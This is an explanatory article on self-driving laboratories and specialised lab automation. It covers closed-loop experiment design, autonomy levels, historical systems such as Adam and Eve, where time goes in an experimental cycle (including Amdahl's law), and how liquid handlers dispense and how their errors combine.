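# Self-driving laboratories and specialised lab automation without general-purpose robots

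## What a self-driving laboratory is

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Chemists and materials scientists use these laboratories to look for better catalysts, thin films, nanoparticles and reaction conditions. Biologists have built others for yeast genetics, drug screening and protein engineering. Most of the hardware is ordinary laboratory equipment, such as pumps, furnaces, incubators, optical readers and liquid handlers (machines that dispense set volumes of liquid), often with a robot arm to carry samples between them.

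Interest in these laboratories comes largely from software's ability to propose molecules, materials and hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has supplied structures for more than 200 million of them, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). Adam, an automated yeast laboratory at Aberystwyth University in Wales, could set up at most 1,000 experiments a day, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010). At that rate, one experiment per predicted protein would take Adam more than five centuries. This comparison only illustrates the difference in scale, because nobody would want to run all those experiments and a predicted structure is not yet a hypothesis.

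The experimental bottleneck is the limit that physical experiments place on research when ideas arrive faster than anyone can test them. People began complaining about it fairly recently. In their 2004 paper *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, King, Whelan and colleagues gave almost the opposite reason for automating science, which was that data in many fields were accumulating faster than scientists could analyse them.

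### One turn of the loop

Suppose a detergent maker wants the recipe in which a stain-removing enzyme works fastest. The recipe can vary in acidity, salt, calcium and a stabiliser. With ten levels of each, there are 10,000 possible recipes, far more than anyone would want to test by hand. Researchers usually describe the work as a cycle of design, make, test and analyse. Here is how it might run, with invented but plausible numbers.

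In the design step, software picks 24 recipes spread across the range. In the make step, a liquid handler dispenses them into a microplate, a standard plate of small wells that each hold one reaction, and adds the enzyme last. In the test step, an optical reader measures how quickly each well changes colour as the enzyme cuts up a dye-tagged substance. In the analyse step, software turns each colour curve into a reaction rate and fits a model of how the rate depends on the four ingredients. The model then predicts the rate for every untested recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The software uses these results to pick 24 more recipes, some close to the best so far and some where its predictions are more uncertain. Bayesian optimisation is the most common method for making this choice. Six rounds use 144 wells, which may well be enough to find a recipe close to the best of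 the 10,000 if the rate varies reasonably smoothly with the ingredients.

King divides the same cycle into seven steps. One of the added steps, between design and make, translates the chosen experiment into a protocol that the equipment can execute. For example, "slightly acidic, with twice the calcium" must become volumes, well positions and an order of movements. A wrong command can break an instrument or waste scarce material.

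A closed loop is a cycle of choosing, running, measuring and learning from experiments that repeats without a person deciding each step. The software has less freedom than the phrase "self-driving" suggests. *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs*, by Canty, Bennett and colleagues, describes the software and hardware as working toward an objective that people define. In the detergent example, people chose the enzyme, the four ingredients and their ranges, and they chose speed as the quantity to maximise. The loop tests only those four ingredients, so it can't reveal whether a fifth matters more.

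### Automation and autonomy

Accounts of self-driving laboratories tend to conflate three kinds of laboratory. The first uses a liquid handler to repeat a fixed script, such as filling the same quality-control plate every morning. The second, a high-throughput laboratory, might run all 10,000 detergent recipes from a list written beforehand. It could finish far more experiments per day than the third kind, the closed loop, but only the closed loop uses early results to decide what to run later.

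A self-driving laboratory needs both automation, in which machines do the physical work of experiments, and autonomy, in which software decides which experiments to run. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Chemistry and Materials Science* (2024) likewise distinguishes automating an experimental workflow from making the planning of experiments autonomous. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* makes the same distinction, noting that biofoundries (automated facilities for engineering organisms) and cloud laboratories (central automated laboratories that users direct remotely) both carry out a human operator's instructions, however sophisticated their machinery. Autonomy can also exist without automation, as when a chemist pipettes by hand whatever recipes an algorithm suggests.

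Testing everything on a list can be the better method when each test costs pennies and the list is finite, because it is simple. Drug companies screen libraries of up to millions of compounds this way. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, call such mass screening slow, wasteful and unintelligent, though they concede that it is simple to automate. Choosing experiments carefully is more useful when they are expensive or slow, or when there are too many possible combinations to list.

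King grades autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, a system does one bounded task, such as analysing data. At level 2, it links several tasks, but people still step in to select, approve or pass along information. At level 3, known as the closed loop, the system selects and runs experiments and updates its model, within a question and an experimental space set by people. A level 4 system would also frame subsidiary questions within a broad field, and a level 5 system would decide which problems are worth working on. The scale measures only how much people intervene, so a level 3 system may make an important discovery, and King accepts that a level 5 system could produce trivial or wrong work. Level 3 is already relevant to the experimental bottleneck, because a laboratory that tests ideas quickly is useful even if all the ideas come from elsewhere.

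### Specialised automation and general-purpose robots

*Application of robotics In the clinical laboratory* (Bunce, Broughton and colleagues, 1989) defined a robot as an apparatus that performs manipulations in three dimensions and can be programmed to repeat or vary them over a long period without human intervention. By that definition many self-driving laboratories are full of robots, so the presence of an arm does little to distinguish specialised automation from general-purpose robots. It is more useful to compare the range of jobs each machine is meant to do and how far people have rebuilt its surroundings to suit it.

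Specialised automation means machines built or arranged for a limited set of laboratory operations. A general-purpose robot is meant to do many kinds of manual work in spaces and with tools made for people, whether or not it has a human shape. The classification of borderline cases depends largely on how the machines are arranged.

The same model of fixed six-axis arm might weld car doors or stack boxes. When it is bolted to a laboratory bench, with a gripper shaped for plates and a short list of programmed positions, it is a plate mover and counts as specialised. *Molecular Pathology, Artificial Intelligence, and New Technologies in Hematologic Diagnostics* describes an example at Copenhagen University Hospital in Gentofte, where two such arms take blood tubes off a conveyor, hold them up for a barcode reader, sort them into racks and load the racks into analysers. An arm on a rail can reach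 further but still counts as specialised, because an engineer has to program every stop.

A mobile robot with one gripper is harder to classify, because the same hardware can do specialised or general-purpose work depending on how the laboratory is set up. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes MARK, a Korean system in which a mobile robot connects separate stations for making nanoparticles, preparing them and measuring their electrochemical behaviour. If each station accepts samples in a standard holder at a known position, the robot only has to move samples between stations, and it counts as specialised automation. If it also opened cupboards, unscrewed bottles and operated instruments through buttons designed for people, it would be doing the job of a general-purpose robot.

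A humanoid counts as a general-purpose robot even when it is only loading a centrifuge, because its human shape is meant to let it use existing rooms and tools. With specialised automation, people have to adapt the task to the machine. A general-purpose robot is supposed to spare them that work, but perception and dexterity are much harder problems for it.

Some self-driving laboratories barely need a robot arm. Lee and colleagues distinguish station-based systems like MARK from compact ones that combine injection, reaction, analysis and cleaning in a single device. AlphaFlow, a compact system, moves its chemicals through tiny channels, so there is no plate or flask to carry. Compact systems are easier to control, but each tends to suit only one application. Station-based systems are easier to add instruments to, but they need more elaborate software, precise robot handling and better ways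 of dealing with errors.

### From hospital conveyor belts to robot scientists

Programmable arms reached laboratories in the early 1980s, and early users had mixed experiences with them. ICI Pharmaceuticals in Macclesfield, England, installed an arm made by the American firm Zymark in October 1984. Plummer, Waterworth and Roberts (1991) recount in *Six years of robots* that developing and validating an automated procedure for measuring one experimental drug in blood plasma took until July 1985. After buying another robot in 1986, the company standardised its systems so that every robot could run any method automated later, and it used them a good deal.

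Hospital laboratories were less interested in robots. Bunce and colleagues compared the robots on sale in 1989 with what a clinical laboratory needed, found that none met the whole specification, and judged it too early for most laboratories to buy one. *The expanding role of robotics in the clinical laboratory* attributed the low demand to purpose-built blood analysers, which already kept the cost of each analysis steady. These specialised machines suited high-volume work, but Bunce and colleagues saw an opening for robots where no dedicated analyser existed or where one did not suit the work, for example with medium-sized batches of different types.

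The most ambitious project of the decade used specialised automation. When Kochi Medical School opened in Japan in 1981, the Ministry of Education limited its clinical laboratory to 19 technicians for the first three years. Masahide Sasaki explains in *Total laboratory automation in Japan past, present and the future* (1998) that his team built an automated laboratory because it would not accept the shortage. The team modified commercial analysers so that conveyor belts could deliver patients' samples to them, and wrote software to link the analysers with doctors' test requests. The laboratory was automated but not autonomous in the scientific sense, because doctors ordered the tests it ran.

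The idea spread widely after 1990, though Sasaki's figures for national university hospitals differ, at 72% in the 1998 article and about 90% in an undated essay, *Expectations relating to future laboratory automation systems*. The essay also describes problems, mostly in connecting machines that worked well enough on their own. No manufacturer made every analyser a hospital needed, and sample racks from different makers were incompatible, so some laboratories used robots to connect the machines regardless of expense. Some had to hire more staff after automating, and at the worst sites an urgent test could not start until the routine batch had finished. Even so, Sasaki reports that most laboratories became faster and that many needed fewer technologists for routine tests.

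Adam, commissioned at the end of 2005, also decided which experiments to run. It was an enclosure containing a freezer, incubators, liquid handlers, a centrifuge, plate readers and three arms to move plates among them. *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords* (Strickland, 2009) makes a point of saying that it was not a humanoid. Its task was to find the genes for "locally orphan" enzymes, which biologists know are present in yeast but have not matched to a gene. In the method Sparkes and colleagues describe, software compared yeast genes with genes for the same enzymes in other organisms and proposed candidates. It then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to predict which nutrients would change the growth of a strain lacking the candidate gene. The machinery grew those strains alongside normal yeast, with and without the nutrients, and measured how cloudy each well became.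 Statistical software tested whether the difference was real.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. The researchers checked three of the conclusions with manual experiments and found support for six more in the literature. In Strickland's report, King called the results modest but real. One conclusion was wrong. The growth data fitted the idea that a certain gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase, but that gene is also involved in regulating metabolism, which could produce the same pattern. The experiments worked properly, but Adam's model had no way of representing that kind of regulation.

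Eve, commissioned in 2009, applied the approach to drug discovery and could screen more than 10,000 compounds a day. It could work as a conventional high-throughput laboratory in two modes, testing every compound on a list and retesting the promising ones. In a third, closed-loop mode, it could learn how a compound's structure relates to its activity and choose the next 64 to test. King, who led the work on both machines, credits Eve with establishing the architecture of the modern self-driving laboratory. Eve's design supports that claim better than its best-known results do. According to Williams and colleagues, Eve used the two conventional modes to search for existing drugs that might treat malaria and other tropical diseases, and the evidence that intelligent selection saves money came from an economic model. Eve also could not synthesise compounds, so its software could choose only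 from those in its store.

Over the past decade the field has grown fastest in chemistry and materials science. Ada makes and measures thin films, using a spin-coater, a hotplate and analytical tools grouped around one robot. A-Lab, at Berkeley, synthesises inorganic powders. In biology, SAMPLE designs, builds and tests proteins in repeated cycles. Lee and colleagues consider this first generation narrow because each system works in a small domain, relies on rules and features that people supplied, and connects poorly with the others.

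### What removing the bottleneck would mean

Specialised automation could reasonably be said to remove the experimental bottleneck if, across a substantial field of research, more and better ideas led to more tested results without a matching increase in people at the bench. It would have to do this without humanoids or other general-purpose robots. Speeding up one step would not be enough, because work would then queue at the next one.

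That requires the whole path from a chosen experiment to a trustworthy result to run without waiting for manual work, except restocking and repairs. Throughput (experiments finished per unit of time) has to keep pace with the proposals worth testing, and cycle time (the wait from choosing an experiment to having its result) has to be short enough for results to guide the next choice. Moving to a new question must not take months of integration labour (the engineering work of connecting, programming and rearranging instruments). The laboratory also has to be affordable.

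Adam did well on the first condition, since people only had to supply yeast strains and consumables, but it fell short on the others. A typical experiment ran for four days, so an idea that depended on its result could not be tested until it finished, however many experiments Adam started each morning. The system was built around growing microbes. Sparkes and colleagues did not consider Adam or Eve cost-effective compared with human scientists, although they expected prices to fall.

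The four-day wait also limits how much any other kind of robot could have helped, because yeast grows at the same rate whichever robot handles it. A more dexterous robot cannot remove a delay that comes from the chemistry or the biology, so the remedy has to be a quicker assay or more experiments in parallel. The case for general-purpose robots therefore depends on reducing the remaining delays, which come from handling that nobody has managed to mechanise at a tolerable price and from the labour of rebuilding a specialised system each time the question changes.

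## Finding the step that limits an experiment

How much a machine can speed up an experiment depends on how much of the delay it removes. To estimate this, a laboratory can divide the time for one cycle into hands-on work, reaction or incubation, measurement, queueing, and design and analysis. Queueing is the easiest to overlook because nothing happens during it. A finished plate may sit on the bench until a reader is free or until someone comes in on Monday.

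### Timing each part

A stopwatch is enough to time hands-on work. In *A side-by-side comparison of the new VITEK MS PRIME*, a study of two machines that identify bacteria, researchers counted only the time when technicians were actively involved as hands-on. They timed the whole process separately, including the minutes a coating took to dry.

Automated equipment can log its own steps. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic system at Argonne National Laboratory that mixes dyes to match a target colour and records when each step starts and ends. Its longest run made 128 colours, one at a time, in 8 hours 12 minutes. Mixing took 5 hours 10 minutes and moving plates between instruments took the other 3 hours 2 minutes, so the run would have taken more than five hours even if the plates had moved instantly.

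Job records can reveal queueing. Fehlis (2025), in *Uncovering Bottlenecks and Optimizing Scientific Lab Workflows with Cycle Time Reduction Agents*, analysed about 5,000 records from a month of pharmaceutical and biotechnology work. Fehlis works for Artificial, whose software collected the records. Completed jobs had waited an average of about 2.4 hours between creation and start, though some may have waited because people scheduled them for later. The average running time ranged from about 35 minutes on some days to about 15 days on others, which suggests that a few odd records distort the averages, so medians would be more reliable.

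The time spent on design and analysis should be measured from when a result arrives until the next experiment is ready to start, including nights. In *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2022) accounted for time this way in computer simulations of catalysts. Setting up and processing the calculations took a researcher about 49 minutes, and software did the same tasks 20 to 1,000 times faster. Calculations that stopped while nobody was checking caused a longer delay, which they estimated at nine hours using a model of working habits. An incubation that ends at 3 a.m. causes the same kind of delay if nobody is there to start the next step.

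Knowing how the time for each step grows with the number of samples also helps. *What MEMS Research and Development Can Learn from a Production Environment*, a paper on making microscopic mechanical devices, models the time for a step as *a* + *bn*, where *a* is a fixed time per run, *b* is the extra time per item and *n* is the number of items. A centrifuge spin is nearly all *a*, while pipetting by hand is mostly *b*. The model leaves out waits for staff and equipment, so subtracting its total from the observed time gives a rough estimate of those waits.

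### Amdahl's law

With these times, simple arithmetic gives the most that any improvement could achieve. Amdahl's law comes from a 1967 argument about computers, in which Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel. His successors wrote the formula, according to *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017). Beal (2015), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied it to the cycle of designing, building and testing engineered organisms:

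S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *S* is how many times faster the whole cycle becomes, *p* is the fraction of the original cycle that the improved steps took, and *s* is how many times faster those steps become. The fraction taken by the unchanged steps is 1 − *p*. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches a limit of 1/(1 − *p*).

Consider a hypothetical cycle of 100 hours with no queueing. Hands-on work and design together take 40 hours, so *p* is 0.4.

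| Step | Original hours | Hands-on work and design ten times faster | Hands-on work and design take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on work | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Incubation | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Measurement | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Design and analysis | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 60 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.56 | 1.67 |

After the tenfold improvement, incubation takes up almost two thirds of the cycle, and better robots or software could save only four more hours. An AI system that did all the design and analysis instantly, with everything else unchanged, would make the cycle 1.11 times faster. Better choices of experiments can also reduce the number of cycles needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a median sixfold reduction across the benchmarks it reviewed.

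Queueing reduces the speed-up further. If samples in the hypothetical cycle also spent 50 hours in queues, the tenfold improvement would shorten the cycle from 150 hours to 114, a speed-up of only 1.32 times.

The formula assumes that steps happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on computer hardware design, points out that the time real work takes depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. If the next free microscope slot is on Thursday, finishing the sample on Tuesday instead of Wednesday doesn't get it imaged any sooner.

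### What laboratories have measured

Some of the most detailed timings come from hospital laboratories, which repeat the same procedures every day. *Clinical Implementation of a High-Throughput Automated Comprehensive Genomic Profiling Test* (Ball, Romanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared manual and automated preparation of tumour DNA and RNA for sequencing at Heidelberg University Hospital. For a batch of 96 samples, a liquid handler cut hands-on time from 23 hours to 6 and the reported total time from 42.5 hours to 24.

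Automation clearly saved labour in Heidelberg, but it may not have saved any time. Every manual time for the large batch is exactly three times the time for a batch a third of the size, apparently because the researchers added up the hours of the three technicians it would need. Three technicians working side by side would finish in about 14 hours, not counting an overnight step that both methods share, and the machine would take longer. With the smaller batch, the machine saved three hours of labour but made the job longer, by one hour according to the paper's text or about four according to its step-by-step timings.

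In other cases automation does shorten the job, until a machine's running time becomes the limit. *Rapid Nanopore Sequencing of Positive Blood Cultures Using Automated Benzyl-Alcohol Extraction* describes a test for bacteria in the blood. Extracting the DNA manually required about 70 minutes of handling. Automation removed most of that handling, but the total time fell only from more than nine hours to about eight, because the sequencer runs for six.

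*Validated workflows for preparing and characterizing core-stained and surface-labeled fluorescent polymer particles* reports that using a pipetting robot to attach dye to plastic particles cut the work from about six and a half hours to three. Four centrifuge spins take 80 to 140 of those 180 minutes. People still had to carry tubes to and from the shaker and centrifuge, which took less than 15 minutes. A general-purpose robot could carry the tubes but could not shorten the spins.

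Handling can take an even smaller share of the total time. In *Performance Evaluation of the Luminex Aries C. difficile Assay*, three hospital tests for a gut bacterium each took one to two hours to run a single sample, with less than four minutes of handling. A robot that did the handling would be most useful at night, when it could start tests that would otherwise wait until morning.

### More results or sooner results

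Automation can increase throughput much more than it shortens the time to get a result. The automated coronavirus testing system in *Development and evaluation of the automated multipurpose molecular testing system PCRpack* let one operator test 564 samples in an eight-hour shift instead of 376, an increase of 50%. The time to get a result fell by only 18%, from 2 hours 28 minutes to 2 hours 1 minute.

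Ten copies of the hypothetical 100-hour line could finish a long list of independent tests in about a tenth of the time one line would need. But a chain of five experiments, each depending on the result of the last, would still take 500 hours. A single line with the improved 64-hour cycle would finish the chain in 320 hours.

Beal makes a similar point about engineered organisms, where the total time is the number of cycles multiplied by the time per cycle. He estimated that one person could prepare about 100 designs per cycle and a robotic system about 10,000, but that cycles could become only about ten times faster than typical cell-culture tests. Parallel testing is enough if the options are few enough to test. In one of his examples, a pathway of three enzymes has fewer than 100 million possible arrangements, which the fastest screening methods could cover. A pathway of five enzymes has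 38 trillion, and ten billion tests would cover less than 0.03% of them.

Running experiments in batches can save time, but it gives the software fewer chances to learn from the results. Ginsburg and colleagues made 128 colours in batches of 1 to 64. Larger batches finished sooner, but smaller ones generally came closer to the target, presumably because the software could learn more often. This is only a rough trend, because they reported one run for each batch size and each run began with random guesses.

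### Waiting that machines cannot shorten

Some waiting is part of the experiment. Biologists often copy a piece of DNA by growing it inside *E. coli* bacteria, and according to Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, each round takes three days or more. The bacteria need a night to form visible colonies and about 24 more hours to grow into a large enough culture. Beal calls the time needed for a test in living cells "an immutable bottleneck".

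Tests of ageing take longer. The usual industrial test of a battery's lifespan takes nearly four years, according to *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025). A study of whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice takes about as long as the mice live, usually two to three years. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that some measurements of a new material take seconds, while a test of its stability in air can take years.

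Waiting for cells to grow or reactions to run would limit even very capable AI. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that these waits can last days or weeks "with no obvious way to speed it up".

### Ways to shorten the wait

Scientists can still change the experiment so that it involves less waiting, though this usually makes the results less accurate. One way is to use a faster-growing organism, such as *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that forms colonies in as little as six hours, compared with at least 14 for *E. coli*. It works well for copying DNA, but it can't replace *E. coli* in a study of how *E. coli* behaves. Tests in cell extracts avoid the growth step and can take only hours, though a gene may behave differently in an extract than in a living cell.

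Smaller samples save time when heat or chemicals have to spread through the material. Diffusion time rises with the square of the distance, so a layer a tenth as thick needs about a hundredth of the time. But cells don't divide any faster in a smaller well. Small samples also dry out more easily and have more surface for their volume, so their results may not hold at full scale. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) gives the example of antibody makers, who use miniature bioreactors to choose growing conditions before moving to large ones.

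A proxy measurement replaces a slow or expensive test with a quick one that correlates with it. Hur and Lee propose estimating the tensile strength of 3D-printed metal from a quick hardness test, and running a tensile test only when the estimate is too uncertain. They have not yet reported results. They warn that the proxy fails if hidden pores weaken the metal, because pressing on the surface can't detect them. The uncertainty estimate may miss the pores for the same reason. A closed loop can make such errors worse, because software that maximises a proxy tends to select samples whose real performance the proxy overestimates.

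A proxy may shorten only one of an experiment's delays, so it helps to check which one. In *Lie Generator Networks Extract EIS-Grade Battery Diagnostics from Pulse Relaxation Data* (2026), researchers predicted how far batteries would degrade from 4.7 minutes of electrical pulses instead of 42 hours of capacity tests, with about the same average error (9.1% against 9.5%). But they spread those minutes over seven check-ups, and the batteries still had to age in between, so the method saves many hours on the test equipment but does not shorten the ageing.

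Early stopping shortens the ageing step. The method in *Discovery Learning* predicts a new battery design's lifespan from its first 50 charging cycles. The researchers estimate that this cuts the test from nearly four years to four weeks, so a team could test about 50 designs one after another in the time one used to take. The average error is 7.2%, so the method could not reliably rank two designs whose lifespans differ by 3%. It could also miss a fault that doesn't show up in the early cycles.

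Sampling a slow reaction as it runs can show when to stop it. *Application of the OBIMAP (One-Bead Interchain Multipeptide Assembly Platform)* reports an example from making the diabetes drug liraglutide. One slow step was about 42% complete after two hours, 60% after four and 90% after nine, so the chemists could stop it at nine hours and save six. Stopping every reaction at two hours would save more time, but it would favour reactions that start quickly over those with the best final yield.

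Canty and colleagues describe using a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the experiment, to supply provisional results while a slow test runs. The model gradually becomes less accurate, and so do proxies when a search moves into unfamiliar materials. It is sensible to keep running the full test on the best candidates and on a few chosen at random, so that errors show up before the software has based many decisions on them.

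### Deciding what to automate first

1. Decide whether the project needs more results or needs each result sooner. For a long list of independent tests, look for the step with the lowest throughput and consider duplicating it. For a chain of dependent experiments, continue with the steps below.
2. Time several complete cycles, including nights and weekends, and record hands-on work separately from machine time and queueing.
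3. Find the critical path, and ignore any step that already finishes before anything needs its output.
4. Calculate how fast the cycle would be if each remaining step took no time. In the hypothetical cycle the ceilings are 1.67 for incubation, 1.43 for hands-on work, 1.25 for measurement, and 1.11 for design and analysis.
5. Starting with the highest ceiling, look for a cheap fix such as a better schedule, a second instrument or a proxy whose error is tolerable. Automate the step if machinery can shorten it at a reasonable cost, and otherwise move to the next.
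6. Time the cycle again before buying anything else, because a different step may now be the slowest.

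## Dispensing liquids into plates

Much of the hands-on work in biology and chemistry is pipetting, which means drawing up a set volume of liquid and releasing it somewhere else. Liquid handlers can do this with very little dexterity or vision. The liquid sits in standard containers at known positions, so the machine only has to travel to programmed coordinates and move a plunger.

### How a liquid handler works

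Most liquid handlers use air displacement, as ordinary hand pipettes do. Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencers, explains the mechanism in its guide to a workstation made by Hamilton. A plunger rises inside a barrel and draws up a column of air, which draws liquid into a disposable plastic tip. Pushing the plunger down releases the liquid. The plunger stays dry, so a new tip is usually enough to prevent contamination. But the air between the plunger and the liquid behaves like a spring. Thick liquids such as glycerol lag behind the plunger, and volatile solvents such as acetone evaporate into the air gap and make the tip drip.

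In positive displacement, the plunger touches the liquid directly, with no air gap between them. This works better for thick and volatile liquids, but the plunger gets wet, so the laboratory has to wash or replace it between liquids.

Acoustic dispensing needs no pipette tips. A pulse of sound throws a droplet upwards from the source well onto a plate that hangs upside down above it, where surface tension holds the liquid. Beckman Coulter's *Echo 525 Acoustic Liquid Handler* lists a droplet size of 25 nanolitres (billionths of a litre), and the machine fires many droplets to deliver up to 5 microlitres (µL, millionths of a litre). It can send liquid from any source well to any destination well (*Smart DNA Fabrication Using Sound Waves*), which is useful when every well has a different recipe, but it can only add liquid, not remove it. In *Resource-efficient Strand-seq library preparation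 in microliter volumes*, a protocol for preparing DNA for sequencing, sound replaces pipetting for every reagent in the main series of reactions, but two steps that wash the DNA on tiny beads still need tips.

Changing tips can take up most of a run. According to Opentrons' *The OT-2*, a page on a popular benchtop machine, a single-channel pipette can fill a 96-well plate in about 4 minutes if it draws up a large volume and divides it among the wells. Returning to the source for each well takes nearly 14 minutes, and using a new tip each time takes more than 41. An eight-channel pipette with new tips takes less than 4.5 minutes. Laboratories can therefore save time by adding shared ingredients first, while the wells are empty and the same tip can be used for all of them.

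Planning the pipette's route can also save time. *Optimization of Robotic Liquid Handling as a Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* (Wu, Wang and Coley, 2025) treats the pipette as a delivery van with limited room and uses logistics software to order its trips. On randomly generated tasks, this cut the running time by up to 37% compared with simple sorting.

The machine also has to find the liquid's surface. A tip that stops too high draws in air, and one that goes too deep comes out with liquid clinging to its outside. Some machines detect the change in electrical capacitance when the tip touches a conductive liquid. Others detect a change in air pressure, which works for nearly all liquids, including foams and organic solvents, according to Hamilton's *Microlab® STAR™ Brochure*. Monitoring the pressure while the tip fills can also reveal a clot or an empty well. Cheaper machines have fewer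 sensors. Opentrons' *Pipettes* says the eight-channel pipette on the company's newer machine, the Flex, can detect liquid only at its two end channels, so an empty well in the middle could go unnoticed.

Microplates share a standard footprint of about 128 by 85 millimetres, whether they have 96 wells or 1,536. Grippers, incubators and readers from different makers can therefore handle the same plate, which was not true of the sample racks in Sasaki's hospital laboratories. Well spacing halves from 9 millimetres on a 96-well plate to 4.5 on a 384-well plate, so a head with 96 tips can fill the denser plate in four passes.

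### One plate from stock solutions to reader

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues at OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks made a green fluorescent protein in an extract of *E. coli*, using recipes chosen by the language model GPT-5. A typical plate had 384 wells, with 20 µL in each. Small volumes saved money because the extract and the DNA encoding the protein accounted for most of the cost.

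Each plate tested 78 recipes with four replicates (wells containing the same recipe) each, filling 312 wells. The first three columns, or 48 wells, held standards, which contained finished protein at 15 known concentrations, with three wells for each. Software used these to convert brightness into grams per litre. The remaining 24 wells held controls. A positive control is a mixture known to work, and a negative control should produce nothing. If the positive control is dim, something has probably gone wrong with the plate, and poor results may not be due to the recipes.

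People prepared and loaded the stock solutions. A bulk dispenser then put 2 µL of buffer into every well, and an acoustic dispenser added up to 11 µL of salts, sugars and other ingredients that differed between recipes. A head with 384 tips delivered 2 µL of DNA to all the reaction wells at once. The bulk dispenser added 5 µL of extract last. The extract contains the machinery that makes protein, so adding it quickly at the end starts all the reactions at nearly the same time.

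A plate reader then checked that the standards and extract were present. The plate was kept at 30 °C for about 20 hours. Afterwards, a dispenser added 60 µL of salt solution to each well to reduce differences in the measured brightness, and another reader took the final measurement.

### How dispensing errors combine

In the early plates, replicates often disagreed badly. The usual measure of such scatter is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. A pipette also has a systematic error, the difference between its average volume and the target. Opentrons specifies a CV of 3.5% and a systematic error of up to 8% when the Flex's single-channel pipette dispenses 1 µL with its smallest tip. The CV falls to 0.75% at 5 µL and 0.5% at 10 µL.

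Suppose the signal in a well is proportional to the amount of each of three reagents: 1 µL of enzyme, 5 µL of a helper molecule and 10 µL of the substance the enzyme acts on. Independent random errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Ignoring small changes in total volume,

CV of the signal = √(3.5² + 0.75² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.6%

The enzyme contributes 94% of the sum under the root, so dispensing the other two reagents perfectly would barely reduce the CV. Diluting the enzyme tenfold and dispensing 10 µL of it would lower the CV to about 1.0%, but would take up 9 µL more of the well.

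Averaging *n* replicates divides the random error by √*n*, so four wells reduce an error of 3.6% to 1.8%, and sixteen reduce it to 0.9%. But if the pipette delivers 8% too little enzyme to every well, the average will be 8% too low regardless of the number of wells. This matters little when comparing wells meant to contain the same volume of enzyme, because the error cancels. It matters more when recipes call for different volumes, because the percentage error changes with the volume.

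The replicates in the early plates had CVs above 40%, far more than the dispensers' specifications would explain. Smith and colleagues diluted several stocks so the acoustic dispenser could transfer them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids forming. The median CV fell to 17%. With four replicates, a 17% CV gives a standard error of 8.5% in each recipe's average and about 12% in the difference between two recipes, so a single plate could not reliably detect a 10% improvement.

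Systematic errors can be much larger than 8%. *Dispensing Processes Impact Apparent Biological Activity* (Ekins, Olechno and Williams, 2013) compared published results for 14 potential drugs that AstraZeneca had tested with both tips and acoustic dispensing. The compounds appeared 1.5 to 276.5 times more potent with acoustic dispensing, and the two methods did not rank them similarly. More replicates with only one of the methods would not have revealed these differences.

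The comparison changed the dilution method as well as the dispenser, though. With tips, the chemists made each dilution from the previous one, while with sound they made every dilution directly from the stock. One of the paper's three authors also worked for the acoustic machine's maker. A 5% volume error repeated over ten successive dilutions compounds to only about 63%, so the largest differences probably had another cause, such as compounds sticking to plastic or chemicals leaching out of it.

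### Recognising failures in the data

Precipitation and bubbles usually show up as scatter between replicates. When solids form in a stock, some wells receive more of the ingredient than others. A bubble in a tip reduces the volume dispensed, and a bubble in a well can distort an optical reading, so either may spoil one replicate without affecting the others.

Wells at the edge of a plate tend to dry out fastest, which makes their contents more concentrated. Evaporation can have a large effect even during a short test. Ayeche, Sid and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling with Browser-Based Remote Supervision and Closed-Loop Experimental Design*, turned a 3D printer into a liquid handler called RAINBOT and checked its volumes by weighing the water it dispensed. Correcting for evaporation changed the average volume for a 100 µL target from 3.2% too low to 3.2% too high.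 Laboratories can seal their plates, put only water in the outer wells, or spread replicates across the plate so that no recipe sits entirely at the edge. An odd result at the edge may also come from the measurement. When Ayeche and colleagues photographed ten wells of the same green mixture, a corner well differed most, which could easily be due to the lighting or the camera angle.

Dead volume is the liquid that a machine needs in its source but cannot dispense, and it affects the last wells filled. *An Automated High-Throughput Screening (HTS) Spotter for 3D Tumor Spheroid Formation* describes a dispenser loaded with exactly enough gel for 48 spots. It dispensed two of the gels consistently for only 44 spots, so it needed about 6 µL extra, compared with more than 50 µL for the previous model. Losing that much is a serious waste when the liquid is a scarce protein.

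Carry-over also depends on the order of dispensing, because a weak sample that follows a strong one through the same tip will read too high. *Towards standardized automated immunomonitoring* found that washable fixed tips were slightly more accurate than disposable ones at 100 µL. The study still used disposable tips for the peptides that stimulated the immune cells, to avoid carry-over and slow washing.

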